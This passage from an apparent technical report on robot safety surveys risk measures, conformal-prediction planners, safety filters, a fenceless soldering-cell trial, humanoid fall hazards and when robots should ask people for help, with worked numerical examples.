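They also question subadditivity and comonotone additivity. Both axioms concern spreading risk over separate tasks, but a humanoid can't separate keeping its torso upright from looking at its target. In factories, there is a further problem with adding up the harm each robot causes separately. Two robots in one aisle can trap a person between them, which neither could do alone.

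Law invariance treats a risk that always falls on the same night cleaner like one of equal size spread over the whole staff. The difference matters to the cleaner, though it may not matter to an insurer. Majumdar and Pavone think law invariance should apply everywhere, and *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeats it with the other axioms for robots that learn by trial and error.

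### Putting a price on an injury

The costs in the aisle example involve an ethical judgement that is easy to miss. They are measured in seconds, and a contact at full speed counts as much as about 17 minutes of lost production. If the designer raised this figure to 35 minutes, and raised the figure for a low-speed contact in proportion, the expected-cost rule would favour slowing down. Someone watching the robot drive past could not tell which figure it used.

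Majumdar and Pavone want costs expressed in money, because this gives them a tangible meaning and could help with insurance. Money is a natural unit for repairs, but someone must still judge how much an injury is worth. HSE's old figure for preventing a death was £1 million. If an hour of production is worth £100, one death costs as much as 36 million seconds of production. If one in a thousand contacts at full speed is fatal, deaths alone bring the average cost of a contact to 36,000 seconds, and the expected cost of keeping speed rises from 1 second to 36. The robot should then slow down, even though conditions in the aisle are the same.

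Many engineers make injury a constraint so that they don't have to set an exchange rate between injury and other outcomes. For contact forces, Pagliarani and colleagues propose a safety margin of 1 − F/F_max, where F is the force and F_max is its limit. The robot may act only if a cautious prediction of the smallest margin is positive. Suppose the limit is 140 newtons and the robot's model predicts that the force will stay below 120 newtons in 95 percent of trials. The margin is 0.14, so the robot may act. If the 95 percent bound is 150 newtons instead, the margin is −0.07 and the robot has to use a fallback.

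An inspector can check a force or a probability against a constraint's limit, but can't easily check whether 1,000 is the right penalty for a bruise. Standards already set limits in this form. A constraint is also less vulnerable to production pressure. If a manager raises the penalty for delay, a robot that minimises expected cost or CVaR may start to accept more contacts, while a constrained robot can still choose only among the actions that the limit permits.

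But a constraint gives the robot no reason to be safer than the limit. Add a fourth option to the example, in which the robot slows down slightly. The delay costs 1, the probability of contact is 0.0004 and a contact costs a further 500. The expected cost is 1.2 and the contact limit of 0.0005 permits it, so the robot would choose this option over slowing down properly, which would save one second but make contact four times as likely. An employer with a duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable could hardly defend that choice. It makes more sense to keep the limit and also set a high penalty for contact, which applies even when the probability is below the limit.

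### Risk over many steps

A risk limit that looks strict for one decision can allow a high risk over a whole shift. If a robot takes 50 steps and each has an independent 1 percent chance of violating a safety distance, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 percent.

To keep the total at 1 percent, the planner can allow each of the 50 steps 0.02 percent. This works even if the steps are not independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The shares don't have to be equal. If the robot passes a worker during only five steps, the planner could allow those steps 0.18 percent each and the other 45 steps 0.002 percent each. The total is then just under 1 percent, and the limit is nine times as high as in an equal split where the robot needs room to manoeuvre. Engineers call this *risk allocation*.

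Each decision's share of the allowed risk becomes tiny when a robot works for hours. A robot that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it may fail at most once in a million hours, as a PL d safety function may, each decision's share is about 3 in 100 billion. A conformal threshold at that level would need about 36 billion calibration cases. This calculation is too pessimistic when errors persist, since misjudging one person for ten decisions in a row is one error, but no reasonable correction would make it practical to collect enough cases.

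A planner that uses CVaR may reject a plan that it is certain to accept one step later. Suppose a robot's route branches in two with equal probability, and the planner accepts a plan if its CVaR, here the average of the worst two-thirds of outcomes, is within budget. The left branch has three equally likely outcomes, in which the final cost is 10 over budget, 10 under and 10 under. On the right branch, they are 20 over, 20 under and 20 under. Once the robot is on either branch, the worst two outcomes average exactly on budget, so the planner accepts the plan. Before the branch, the worst four of the six outcomes are 20 over, 10 over, 10 under and 10 under, which average 2.5 over budget, so the planner rejects it.

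Majumdar and Pavone describe a similar case and recommend applying the measure one step at a time, working backwards. The risk at each step is the immediate cost plus the measured risk of everything after it. This removes the contradiction, but they admit that the result is harder to interpret. For example, a works council can discuss the average of the worst 1 percent of shifts, but would find it hard to discuss a worst 1 percent of a worst 1 percent, nested 50 times.

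### Keeping clear of predicted motion

To calculate the probability of contact, a planner has to predict where people will be. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built a planner that works with any prediction method:

1. They record how people walk through the scene, train a network to predict their paths, and keep some recordings for calibration.
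2. They divide the allowed failure probability equally among the steps. With 5 percent and 20 steps, each step gets 0.25 percent.
3. For each step ahead, they set a conformal threshold on the prediction error at that rate. With 2,000 calibration paths, this is the fifth-largest error.
4. The planner looks for the cheapest route that stays at least a safety distance plus this error away from every predicted position.
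5. The robot carries out the first move, observes where people actually went, and plans again.

In a simulation with three pedestrians, all the prediction regions held for 498 of 500 test paths, more than the 475 the method guaranteed. Replanning after each move reduced the average cost of the route by 11 percent compared with following the original plan. In a second simulation, a car crossed a junction with four pedestrians 100 times and broke the safety distance once, while the guarantee allowed five violations.

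The second result supports the guarantee less strongly than it appears to. The car drove for 60 planning steps, but Lindemann and colleagues calibrated for only 30 because they had too few recordings. They also let the planner break the distance constraint slightly so that it could always find a route. Strictly, the guarantee applies only if a route that satisfies the constraint exists at every step. A follow-up, *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024), updates the regions so that such a route remains available, and also reports tighter regions.

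The guarantee also assumes that the robot doesn't influence how people move. That may be roughly true of a cautious car at a junction. But in a narrow aisle, people step aside, speed up to get past first, or stop to see what the robot will do. Recordings made without the robot don't include these reactions.

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to industrial arms and tried to reach the failure rates of machine safety. From two seconds of camera images, their system predicts where 13 of a person's joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds and draws a conformal sphere around each. The controller adds a complete braking manoeuvre to each planned movement and allows the movement only if the arm can't touch any of the predicted body regions before it stops. Otherwise the arm continues with the last plan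 that passed the check, which also ends in a stop.

They used recorded human motion to compare several ways of drawing the regions. The last column gives an upper bound, at 99.999 percent confidence, on how many times per hour the arm touches a person after the check has passed.

| How the regions are drawn | Median volume, m³ | Volume exceeded in 5% of cases, m³ | Contacts per hour, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
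| Joints may move at 2 m/s in any direction | 0.686 | 3.244 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, each joint and moment separately | 0.090 | 0.651 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, whole prediction at once | 0.413 | 6.352 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The network's own uncertainty, uncalibrated | 0.011 | 0.174 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

Calibration with separate conformal regions lowers the bound from about one contact every 62 hours to just below one per million hours, the upper limit for PL d. These regions are also 7.6 times smaller than those from the fixed speed of 2 metres per second. This work is among the most direct attempts so far to connect the error rates of learning methods with those of safety engineering.

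Thumm and colleagues first estimate how often a prediction fails, meaning that at least one joint leaves its region at some moment. A joint leaves any single region only 0.016 percent of the time, but a prediction contains 130 regions, and they use a failure probability of 1.3 percent for the whole prediction. They then replay the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated arm. Only four of these placements produce a contact that the check missed.

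Most of the reduction from 1.3 percent to one in a million hours therefore comes from people usually being out of the robot's path. In the simulation, a person is in the path for 2.3 minutes an hour. If the rate grows in proportion to that time, about seven more seconds an hour would push the bound above the PL d limit, and a person in the path all the time would raise it to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. A designer who had already chosen a lower performance level because people are rarely present would count their absence twice by also using the one-in-a-million figure.

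The data are also limited. The calibration recordings come from one person and the test recordings from another, and the researchers removed movements faster than 2 metres per second, which would exclude many falls. They tested the system on a real arm, which always stopped before the operator could reach it, but they don't report the number of trials. They state that the bound is necessary but not sufficient for PL d, because the system has a single channel and no backup if its hardware fails.

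### Adjusting caution from experience

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, leave out the prediction regions and adjust the robot's caution directly. A single number λ controls how boldly the robot acts. After each decision the robot observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the number:

λ_new = λ + η(ε − ℓ)

Here ε is the average loss the designer accepts, and the learning rate η sets how fast the robot adapts. In one of their examples, a robot picks items from a conveyor belt, λ is the belt's speed, and ℓ is the share of grasps that fail. If ε is 5 percent and η is 0.1, the speed falls by 0.015 after a period in which 20 percent of grasps fail and rises by 0.005 after a period with no failures.

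The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After t decisions, the average loss is exactly ε + (λ₁ − λ_now)/(ηt), where λ₁ is the starting value. The average can exceed the target by much only if λ has fallen a long way. It can't keep falling if there is a setting λ_safe below which losses are low within K decisions, since low losses push it up again. This gives

average loss ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K) / t

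With λ₁ − λ_safe = 0.5, η = 0.1 and K = 10, the excess is at most 15/t. For a target of 5 percent, the average loss is at most 20 percent after 100 decisions and 6.5 percent after 1,000. As with adaptive conformal prediction, the guarantee holds even if conditions keep changing, provided the safe setting exists.

Lekeufack and colleagues simulated the conveyor 1,000 times, and the average share of failed grasps stayed within the 5 percent target. In their model, this share is a fifth of the belt speed, on a scale where the top speed is 1, so the highest permitted speed is 0.25. The robot didn't have this information, but it picked about as many items as a robot that had it.

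A navigation experiment placed a simulated robot in a video of a busy crossing. The robot had to keep an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. At three of four learning rates it reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision, and at the lowest rate it took 20 seconds and collided. A planner that avoided adaptive conformal regions took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at every learning rate tested. These results come from a single scene, and a factory would have to find a suitable learning rate without anyone getting hurt.

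The guarantee only limits average loss, which is acceptable for dropped parts but not for injuries. Even in its best run, the robot came within 1.3 metres of someone, and the rule allowed this because the robot was farther away at other times. If ℓ is 1 for a contact and 0 otherwise, the bound in the example permits 15 contacts on top of the target, however strict the target is. With a target of one contact per million decisions, it permits 16 in the first million. The robot also learns caution around people only by getting too close to them. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) combines the update with control barrier functions, which restrict how fast a robot may approach an unsafe state, but its guarantee is still a bound on average loss. An industrial robot could sensibly use the rule to adjust belt speed or grip force within limits that other safeguards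 set to protect people.

### Choosing among the actions a policy proposes

Many VLAs can propose several actions for the same scene, and a decision rule can then choose among them. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) samples ten candidates at each step. A small additional network estimates the 90th percentile, rather than the average, of each candidate's deviation from what a human demonstrator would have done, and the robot executes the candidate with the lowest estimate. This is a value-at-risk rule at a level of 10 percent, with deviation from the demonstration as the loss.

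In 300 simulated trials per method, the VLA alone succeeded 56 percent of the time. Choosing a candidate at random gave 57 percent, averaging all ten gave 66 percent, and the new rule gave 73 percent. Averaging, which needs no extra network, therefore gave more than half of the improvement. In 720 runs on a real arm with changed light, camera angles and clutter, the rule did better than the VLA alone and at least about as well as averaging.

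The method's conformal correction adds the same amount to all ten predictions, so it does not affect which candidate the robot chooses. Lyu and colleagues state that the guarantee is for individual candidates. It applies to a candidate picked in advance, but the robot picks the one with the lowest prediction, which the network is more likely to have underestimated.

Deviation from a demonstration is also a poor measure of harm. A valid but unusual grasp gets a bad score, which is an acknowledged limitation. Near people, it matters more that a harmful action can get a good score. If a worker's hand is on the tray and no demonstration included a hand, the action closest to the demonstrations may crush the hand.

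### When every action looks too risky

A cautious rule can leave a robot with no permitted action, which roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*. Suppose a person stands in the middle of an aisle 3 metres wide and could walk at 1.6 metres per second in any direction. After less than a second, the region where the person might be covers the full width of the aisle. A planner that avoids this region and looks several seconds ahead will find no way through, even if the person is standing still.

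Lindemann and colleagues ran into a form of this problem when their simulated car had to plan the whole crossing at the start. The regions for the later steps were so large that no permitted route existed. In the video tests by Lekeufack and colleagues, the planner with adaptive regions froze because it had mispredicted the movement of a distant pedestrian outside its path, and the error enlarged the regions around everyone. Their most cautious planner never reached its goal.

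Stopping is not always safe either. Some of the collisions in those tests happened when pedestrians ran into the stationary robot, partly because the pedestrians were recorded and couldn't react to it. People in a factory can react, but if a robot stops for no visible reason, someone may go up to check it, and many of the deaths in the accident record began that way.

Planning only a few seconds ahead and then replanning reduces the problem because the regions stay small, but the robot may drive into a situation with no good way out. Another approach is to model how people respond, so that the robot can expect someone to make room as it edges forward. People get through crowds this way, but Lindemann and colleagues note that such models come without quantifiable safety guarantees. A robot that relies on people to move also exposes them to a risk they did not choose.

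*Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (Yusuf, Nasir and Khan, 2026) describes a robot that varies how much room it leaves a worker. The paper defines three circles around the worker: one for normal work, a larger one for outstretched arms, and the largest for a fall. Always using the largest would be safest but would leave the robot little space, so the robot estimates the worker's activity, motivation and aggression, which it can't observe directly, and uses these estimates to choose its action. The paper tests this only in simulation. A fall is rare and gives little warning, so a robot that maximises its expected reward will usually be using one of the smaller circles when it happens.

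Ordering tasks well can prevent some of these problems. *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* (2025) points out that a task planner that ignores safety sends the robot and worker to the same place and causes more safety stops. If the robot fetches parts from the left rack while the worker is at the right one, its motion planner is less often left without a good option. A robot can also move its camera to get a better view before it acts. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend testing whether a robot becomes less cautious once its uncertainty is gone, and a robot that keeps crawling after the aisle has cleared would fail that test.

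## Slowing, stopping and asking for help during operation

A robot with a sensible decision rule can still choose badly if its estimate of the scene is wrong. Engineers therefore often put a simpler component between the learned policy and the motors. The policy proposes an action many times a second, and the component passes it on, slows it down, alters it or replaces it with a stop. The component only has to detect when a motion would break a limit, such as a minimum distance from a person, so it doesn't need the skills to solder a cable or pack a box. An engineer can write that limit down and test it.

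Designs differ in how finely they intervene. A protective stop either lets the robot run or halts it, and a speed limiter adds one or two settings in between. A *safety filter* searches for the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed, so the robot can often carry on with its task. Finer intervention loses less production time, but it needs better measurements and more software, and someone has to show that both are reliable.

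### How a safety filter works

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a number h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For a robot that can change its velocity at once, the filter works like this:

1. The engineer defines the limit. If the robot must stay at least 0.4 metres from a person, then h = d − 0.4, where d is the distance in metres.
2. The engineer restricts how fast h may shrink, with the rule ḣ ≥ −γh. Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and γ is a constant. With γ = 2 per second and a distance of 0.6 metres, h is 0.2 and may fall by at most 0.4 metres per second.
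3. The policy proposes a velocity, for example 0.8 metres per second towards the person and 0.6 sideways.
4. The filter finds the velocity u that minimises ‖u − u_policy‖² among those that obey the rule. It cuts the approach speed to 0.4 and leaves the sideways speed at 0.6.
5. The robot moves for a fraction of a second, measures the distance again and repeats the calculation.

The rule implies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so h can approach zero but never go below it. If the person walks towards the robot at 0.5 metres per second, that speed also counts towards ḣ, and the robot has to back away at 0.1 metres per second.

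Real robots can't change velocity instantly. A robot heading straight for a standing person at the highest permitted speed has to brake at γ times that speed. With γ = 2 and a speed of 1 metre per second, that is 2 metres per second squared. The robot in the earlier distance example can brake at up to 3.33 metres per second squared. If the engineer had chosen γ = 5, the robot would have to brake at 5 metres per second squared, which it can't do, so it would overshoot the limit.

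A *reachability* check avoids this problem by accounting for braking. For example, the arm controller that Thumm and colleagues tested allows a movement only if the arm could still stop before touching any place the person might reach in that time.

Both methods depend on accurate inputs. An engineer can subtract the sensor's position error from h, but that doesn't protect a person the camera misses. The filter can also fail to find a safe command, for example when backing away from one worker means approaching another.

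### A soldering cell without a fence

Neuromeka, a South Korean robot maker, has run a robot that uses machine learning on a live production line at its factory in Pohang, with no fence around the robot. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, who all work for Neuromeka, describe the trial in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026). The robot has two arms, one with a gripper and one with a soldering iron. It picks up the core of an electric motor, places it in a holder, pushes three cables through holes with 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres of clearance, and solders them. Skilled workers used to do this by hand.

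An ordinary program decides the order of the steps, and pre-taught motions handle the repetitive ones. Learned controllers handle only grasping the motor, inserting the cables and guiding the soldering iron, and each needed less than 20 minutes of training data. The robot produced 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, not counting three stoppages. Of 324 insertion-and-soldering operations, 322 (99.4 percent) succeeded. Both failures involved the black cable. Each motor has only one, so two motors needed repair and the other 106 (98.1 percent) were right first time.

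A laser sensor in the corner of the cell scans the space in three dimensions. Ten times a second, a neural network predicts which 5-centimetre cubes of that space contain something other than the robot. The robot stops if more than 0.1 percent of the *stop zone*, which covers the working area, is occupied. The *slow-down zone* around it extends 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table. If only this outer zone is more than 0.1 percent occupied, the robot slows to 70 percent of its normal speed. When the person leaves, the robot resumes by itself.

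With Kim and colleagues' dimensions, the stop zone contains about 8,900 cubes, so the threshold is about nine, or just over a litre. A forearm reaching in should exceed it, but a few fingertips at the edge probably wouldn't.

The network also learned about obstacles only in simulation, where boxes of various sizes stood in for people. Training used less than eight minutes of real recordings, which showed the cell with nobody in it and taught the network to stop reporting obstacles that weren't there. This is a reasonable way to reduce false alarms, but it could also teach the network to overlook a person's arm in an unusual position. Kim and colleagues don't report how often the monitor misses people.

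Kim and colleagues calculated how hard the robot could hit someone. At 70 percent speed, the more energetic arm carries at most 0.295 joules of kinetic energy, which they compare with energy limits from SARA, a framework for reachability checks. Energy grows with the square of speed, so the same arm would carry about 0.60 joules at full speed. The last column uses this full-speed value.

| Body region | Limit, joules | Share of limit at 70% speed | Share of limit at full speed |
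|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.11 | 268% | 547% |
| Hand | 0.49 | 60% | 123% |
| Lower arm | 1.30 | 23% | 46% |
| Upper arm | 1.50 | 20% | 40% |
| Chest | 1.60 | 18% | 38% |

Contact with the face exceeds the limit for the face even at reduced speed. The tools stay between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor, and a worker who bends down to look at a solder joint puts their face at that height. Kim and colleagues consider this contact unlikely because the tools are below most people's heads, but that is true only of people standing upright. Reducing the slow-down speed from 70 to about 43 percent would bring the contact within the limit, which only requires changing a setting.

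The calculation for hands depends on the monitor detecting them. If it misses a hand, the arm doesn't slow down, and the contact can exceed the limit by about a quarter. The limits in the table also apply only to blunt contact with a body part that is free to move, so they don't cover a hand trapped against the holder or a burn from the soldering iron.

Kim and colleagues recorded the making of ten motors with workers present, then replayed the data with different safety rules to estimate how much each rule added to production time. The monitor added an estimated 9 percent, compared with 23 percent for a conventional rule that stops the robot whenever the sensor detects anything within 0.2 metres of the table. During the long run, the robot made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, or one every 172 seconds. This is about 8 percent longer than the 159 seconds it takes without interruptions,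 which is consistent with the estimate for the monitor. An experienced worker takes about 141 seconds per motor but also needs breaks.

Kim and colleagues call the monitor a "factory-validated research prototype rather than a certified industrial safety system" and say that formal certification would need more rigorous validation. The trial is good evidence that a robot of this kind can do useful work around people, but weak evidence about safety, because five hours without an injury would be likely whether the stop function failed once a month or once a century.

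### The argument from a certified stop

If an uncertified monitor is the weak point, the obvious answer is to fit a certified one. The argument is that a certified stop makes the AI's mistakes harmless, because the robot will halt before it can hurt anybody, whatever the policy does. Certification supports part of this, since it shows that the stop function rarely fails once something triggers it. The conclusion also needs four premises about the workplace:

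1. A simple sensor can detect the hazard.
2. Stopping is safe, and quick enough.
3. Stops are rare enough that nobody disables them.
4. All harm comes through distance and force.

All four can be true for an arm that is bolted to the floor behind a light curtain and handles cool, blunt parts. When they are, the argument is sound, and the policy's errors only reduce production. Much industrial work can be done this way, and a company that can set up its robot like this probably should.

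*Simple sensing* works when the hazard is a person being near the robot. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1, an arm that can move at up to 10 metres per second, had been certified for use without a fence, with all its safety functions at PL d. The company's press release says the arm measures the range to objects around it. At Neuromeka, a simple distance rule produced many false alarms in the cluttered cell, so the engineers replaced it with a network. Simple sensing is even harder to use when people are supposed to be close to the robot, because a scanner can't distinguish a hand resting on the table from a hand under the part the robot is about to put down.

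*Quick stopping* depends on numbers that are easy to get wrong. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second crosses Neuromeka's slow-down zone in 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, which gives the monitor two to four readings. Kim and colleagues also tried a stop zone that grows with the robot's speed, assuming a stopping time of 0.01 seconds and a braking distance of 5 millimetres. Those values match an arm that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at about ten times the acceleration of gravity. If the stopping time were 0.3 seconds, as in the earlier distance example, the person's movement alone would add 0.58 metres to the required distance at their assumed human speed of 2 metres per second.

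Restarting after a stop can also be dangerous. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collects 126 events in which a humanoid caused or nearly caused harm, including six mishaps during a stop or restart. A robot that resumes by itself, as Neuromeka's does, must correctly detect that the person has left.

*Rare stops* matter because every stop reduces output. Over eight hours, a robot that needs 159 seconds per motor could make 181 motors without interruptions. With Neuromeka's monitor it would make about 166, and with the conventional distance rule about 147. A manager who is 34 motors short every shift has a reason to interfere with the rule. Shrinking the zone or raising the threshold from 0.1 to 1 percent would have much the same effect as disconnecting the safeguard. A certified system can protect such settings with a password, but somebody on site usually has it.

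Distance and force don't account for burns from the soldering iron or mistakes in the product. In both of Neuromeka's failures, a cable snapped into its hole and vibrated, briefly looking fully inserted. The success detector triggered, the program moved on, and the cable settled halfway out. Nobody was near the robot, so there was no reason for a safety function to activate. An operator found the faults during routine inspection. Otherwise, a loose connection could have caused harm months later, wherever the motor ended up.

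### When stopping means falling

The assumption that stopping is safe is hardest to apply to humanoids, because they stay upright only by constantly adjusting their joints. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you".

A falling humanoid releases far more energy than any contact limit allows. Digit 5, Agility's new humanoid, weighs 129 kilograms and is 1.81 metres tall. If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres in a fall, it releases about 1,000 joules, compared with the limit of 1.6 joules for the chest in the Neuromeka analysis. Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath, but even 1 percent would be about six times the limit. Making the robot walk more slowly hardly reduces this energy, because it comes from the robot's height. If the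 robot topples without bending, it covers 1.81 metres of floor, more than the 1.21 metres of separation in the earlier example.

A robot falling onto a person was the most common kind of event in Wen's collection, accounting for 18 of 126. The collection draws on research papers, company reports and online videos, so these shares are a poor guide to how often each kind of accident happens in factories. In a typical fall in the videos, a foot slipped, the torso jerked and the body shifted sideways, all within about 1.2 seconds. An automatic system could react in that time, but a bystander might not.

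The usual compromise is a *category 1* stop, which keeps the motors powered until the machine has come to rest, whereas a *category 0* stop removes power at once. According to The Robot Report, Agility Robotics added a category 1 stop to an earlier version of Digit, along with a safety controller that meets PL d. Agility writes in *Built for the Real World* that this was "still not enough to guarantee the safety of people" nearby, so it kept every Digit it deployed behind barriers. A certified controller can ensure that the stop command arrives, but the robot may still fall.

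Legged robots also need room to stop. *Emergency Stop Procedures*, part of the manual for Rainbow Robotics' RBQ robot, tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about 1 metre on flat ground and possibly more on slopes. In the document's example, the robot travels 0.25 metres after the stop command before coming to a standstill.

Makers have proposed several answers:

- *Sit down.* Digit 5 can walk around people, stand still or lower itself into a sitting position. A separate safety controller triggers these responses when someone comes too close, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*.
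- *Collapse in a controlled way.* Neura Robotics, a German company, makes a humanoid of about 80 kilograms called 4NE1. If a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to regain its balance. Neura's founder, David Reger, says that if this fails, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building.
- *Do without legs.* The Californian company Dexmate mounts long arms on a wheeled base and puts the battery in the base, so that the robot stays upright without power.

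Wheels solve the problem most completely, but a wheeled robot can't handle stairs or rough ground. A controlled collapse makes the danger area smaller, but 80 kilograms can still land on the feet of anyone inside it, and the collapse has to work when a joint has just failed. Sitting down gives the robot a real safe state, but the robot has to keep its balance for a second or more while it lowers itself, and it may be holding a load of up to 23 kilograms.

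A separate stop is meant to take control away from the robot's complicated software, as it does on an arm. A humanoid's stop can't fully do this, because the robot needs some of its most complicated software, the part that keeps it balanced, to stop. In many humanoids that part is itself a trained network.

Humanoids usually respond to a stop command with a fixed manoeuvre, whether or not it can succeed from their current posture. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) instead trains a stopping policy, along with networks that estimate whether the policy can still bring the robot safely to rest. If they estimate that it can, the robot makes a controlled stop. Otherwise it switches to damping, in which the joints resist movement so that the robot sinks rather than drops. This is probably better than always using the same manoeuvre, but the estimate can be wrong, and nobody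 can assign the stop a performance level without evidence of the estimate's error rate.

No published international standard covers this hazard in industrial humanoids yet. ISO lists the planned standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft under consultation. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It applies only in workplaces that are closed to the public or restrict public access. The draft excludes underground and nuclear use, as well as robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled only by an operator. This second exclusion could apply to some of today's remote-controlled humanoids. A second part, on integrating these robots into a workplace, is to follow.

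The project formally began in May 2025, and publication is planned for about May 2028. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that this is fast for the field. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. The draft was still in committee review when Agility presented Digit 5 in September 2026, as TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reported. Agility expects the robot to be generally available by the end of 2027, so its first customers will probably have to judge its safety without the finished standard.

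### Asking a person

A robot that has stopped safely can ask a person what to do next, but it will make mistakes if it asks too rarely and save no labour if it asks all the time. KnowNo, a method that Ren, Dixit and colleagues published in 2023, uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask. A language model gives each of several possible next steps a probability, and the steps that score above a threshold set from calibration cases form the prediction set. The robot carries out the step if the set contains only one, and asks for help if it contains more.

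Suppose a worker asks for "the wrench", and the robot has been calibrated to keep every option with a probability of at least 30 percent. The model gives 48 percent to the torque wrench, 41 percent to the open-end wrench and 11 percent to a ring spanner. Two options remain, so the robot asks which one the worker wants. If the torque wrench had 80 percent, it would be the only option left, and the robot would fetch it without asking.

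The calibration ensures that the set contains an acceptable option at a chosen rate, say 85 percent. If the person always answers correctly, the robot ends up with an acceptable plan at least that often. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* that KnowNo also assumes the robot can carry out the plan it settles on. A robot could still fail at the task, for example by dropping a wrench, after asking a sensible question and getting a clear answer.

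Their own method includes the robot's abilities in the decision:

1. The policy proposes ten sequences of actions for the current scene.
2. A *world model*, a network that predicts what the cameras would show next, simulates the outcome of each.
3. A vision-language model describes each outcome in words, for example "the robot puts the cup in the left bin". The method merges identical descriptions and adds the option "none of the above".
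4. The vision-language model gives every option a probability, and a conformal threshold decides which ones stay in the set.
5. If a single action remains, the robot *acts*. If several options remain, it *asks* a question in words. If only "none of the above" remains, a person takes over by remote control, and the robot *learns* a correction from what the person did.

Yuan and colleagues set the threshold using 80 labelled cases and a target of 85 percent. They also required the set to contain every acceptable option, rather than just one as in KnowNo, so that the robot doesn't guess between two readings of an instruction.

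In one test, a real robot arm had to put a cup into one of two bins. On 20 ambiguous instructions, such as "move the cup to a bin", the policy alone succeeded 35 percent of the time. The table compares an earlier method, which uses an uncalibrated vision-language model, with the new method before and after learning.

| Ambiguous instructions | Right action | Wrong action | Needed help and asked | Asked needlessly |
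|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 50% | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| Acting and asking | 65% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| After learning | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Calibration and questions reduced wrong actions from 40 to 10 percent, the most important result for safety. Learning then raised the success rate but also doubled the number of trials with wrong actions, from two to four. With clear instructions, that number rose from one in 20 trials to two in 20. These numbers are too small to prove a trend, but they show how a robot's success rate can rise while it stops asking for help in cases where it still needs it.

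The new method also needed less human effort. In the cup task, people intervened during 6 percent of the robot's steps, compared with 10 percent when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16 percent when disagreement among several networks triggered a request for help. But Yuan and colleagues count a question in words as one step, no matter how long the person takes to answer. They also assume that the world model's predictions come true and that the descriptions are correct and complete. If a colleague's hand moves into the bin after the prediction, none of the options will reflect it.

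### The limits of the human answer

A person usually needs several seconds to read a question, study a camera image and reply, while the robot in the distance example can stop in 0.4 seconds. Asking for help therefore can't prevent an imminent collision. It only works if the robot can wait safely, which for a humanoid probably means sitting down first.

The person may not know the answer either. In the earlier example of a person half hidden by a pallet, a remote supervisor looking at the same image can't tell whether that person is about to step out. Someone on the spot could, but they would have to walk over to the robot. (Robots in mines or on power lines may have nobody nearby at all, which the next section discusses.)

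Operators have less attention to spare than it may seem. During Neuromeka's run, the operator came to the cell every 12 to 15 minutes, or 20 to 26 times in all, and twice forgot to load the cables. These lapses were harmless and hardly surprising, since the robot's main benefit was that the operator could do other work between visits. Neuromeka later added checks for eight kinds of fault, several of which stop the robot and call the operator. In staged tests, the checks detected 96.7 percent of missing or wrong cables but only 78 percent of soldering failures, so people still have to inspect the finished motors for faults the checks miss.

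Routine questions can also lead a supervisor to approve whatever the robot recommends without looking. If the recommendation is correct 95 percent of the time, a supervisor who always approves it will be right just as often, and their record will look fine until a wrong approval injures somebody's hand. An employer could check for this by mixing in test questions with known answers, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans.

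Finally, the economics of learned robots depend on one person supervising many of them. Suppose that, on average, each robot works for 20 minutes before it needs an answer and each answer takes two minutes. If both times vary randomly, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about one minute with five robots, three and a half minutes with ten, and 18 minutes with twenty. With twenty robots, each would spend only half its time working, and the supervisor would be answering questions almost constantly.

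Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that robots ask for help independently of each other. Robots with the same software tend to have trouble with the same things, such as a new type of packaging or low sun through a window. If ten of them ask at the same moment, the last one waits 18 minutes, and the supervisor is under pressure to answer quickly instead of carefully.

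## Infrastructure: damage to equipment, services and the public

A drone beside a power line or a robot inside a wrecked reactor may have nobody within reach, so limits on distance and contact force hardly matter. But a mistake can black out a town, pollute a water supply or leave the robot where nobody can retrieve it. A drone also can't simply switch off in flight, because it would fall, as a walking humanoid would.

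### Consequences beyond the machine

Infrastructure operators have to account for several kinds of harm besides injury to their own staff. A robot's mistake can interrupt a service such as electricity or rail transport, and the interruption can *cascade*, meaning that one failure overloads or disables other parts of the network. The mistake can also harm third parties, who have nothing to do with the robot's work and never agreed to its risk. The robot can also get stuck, which is worst if it blocks the only way in.

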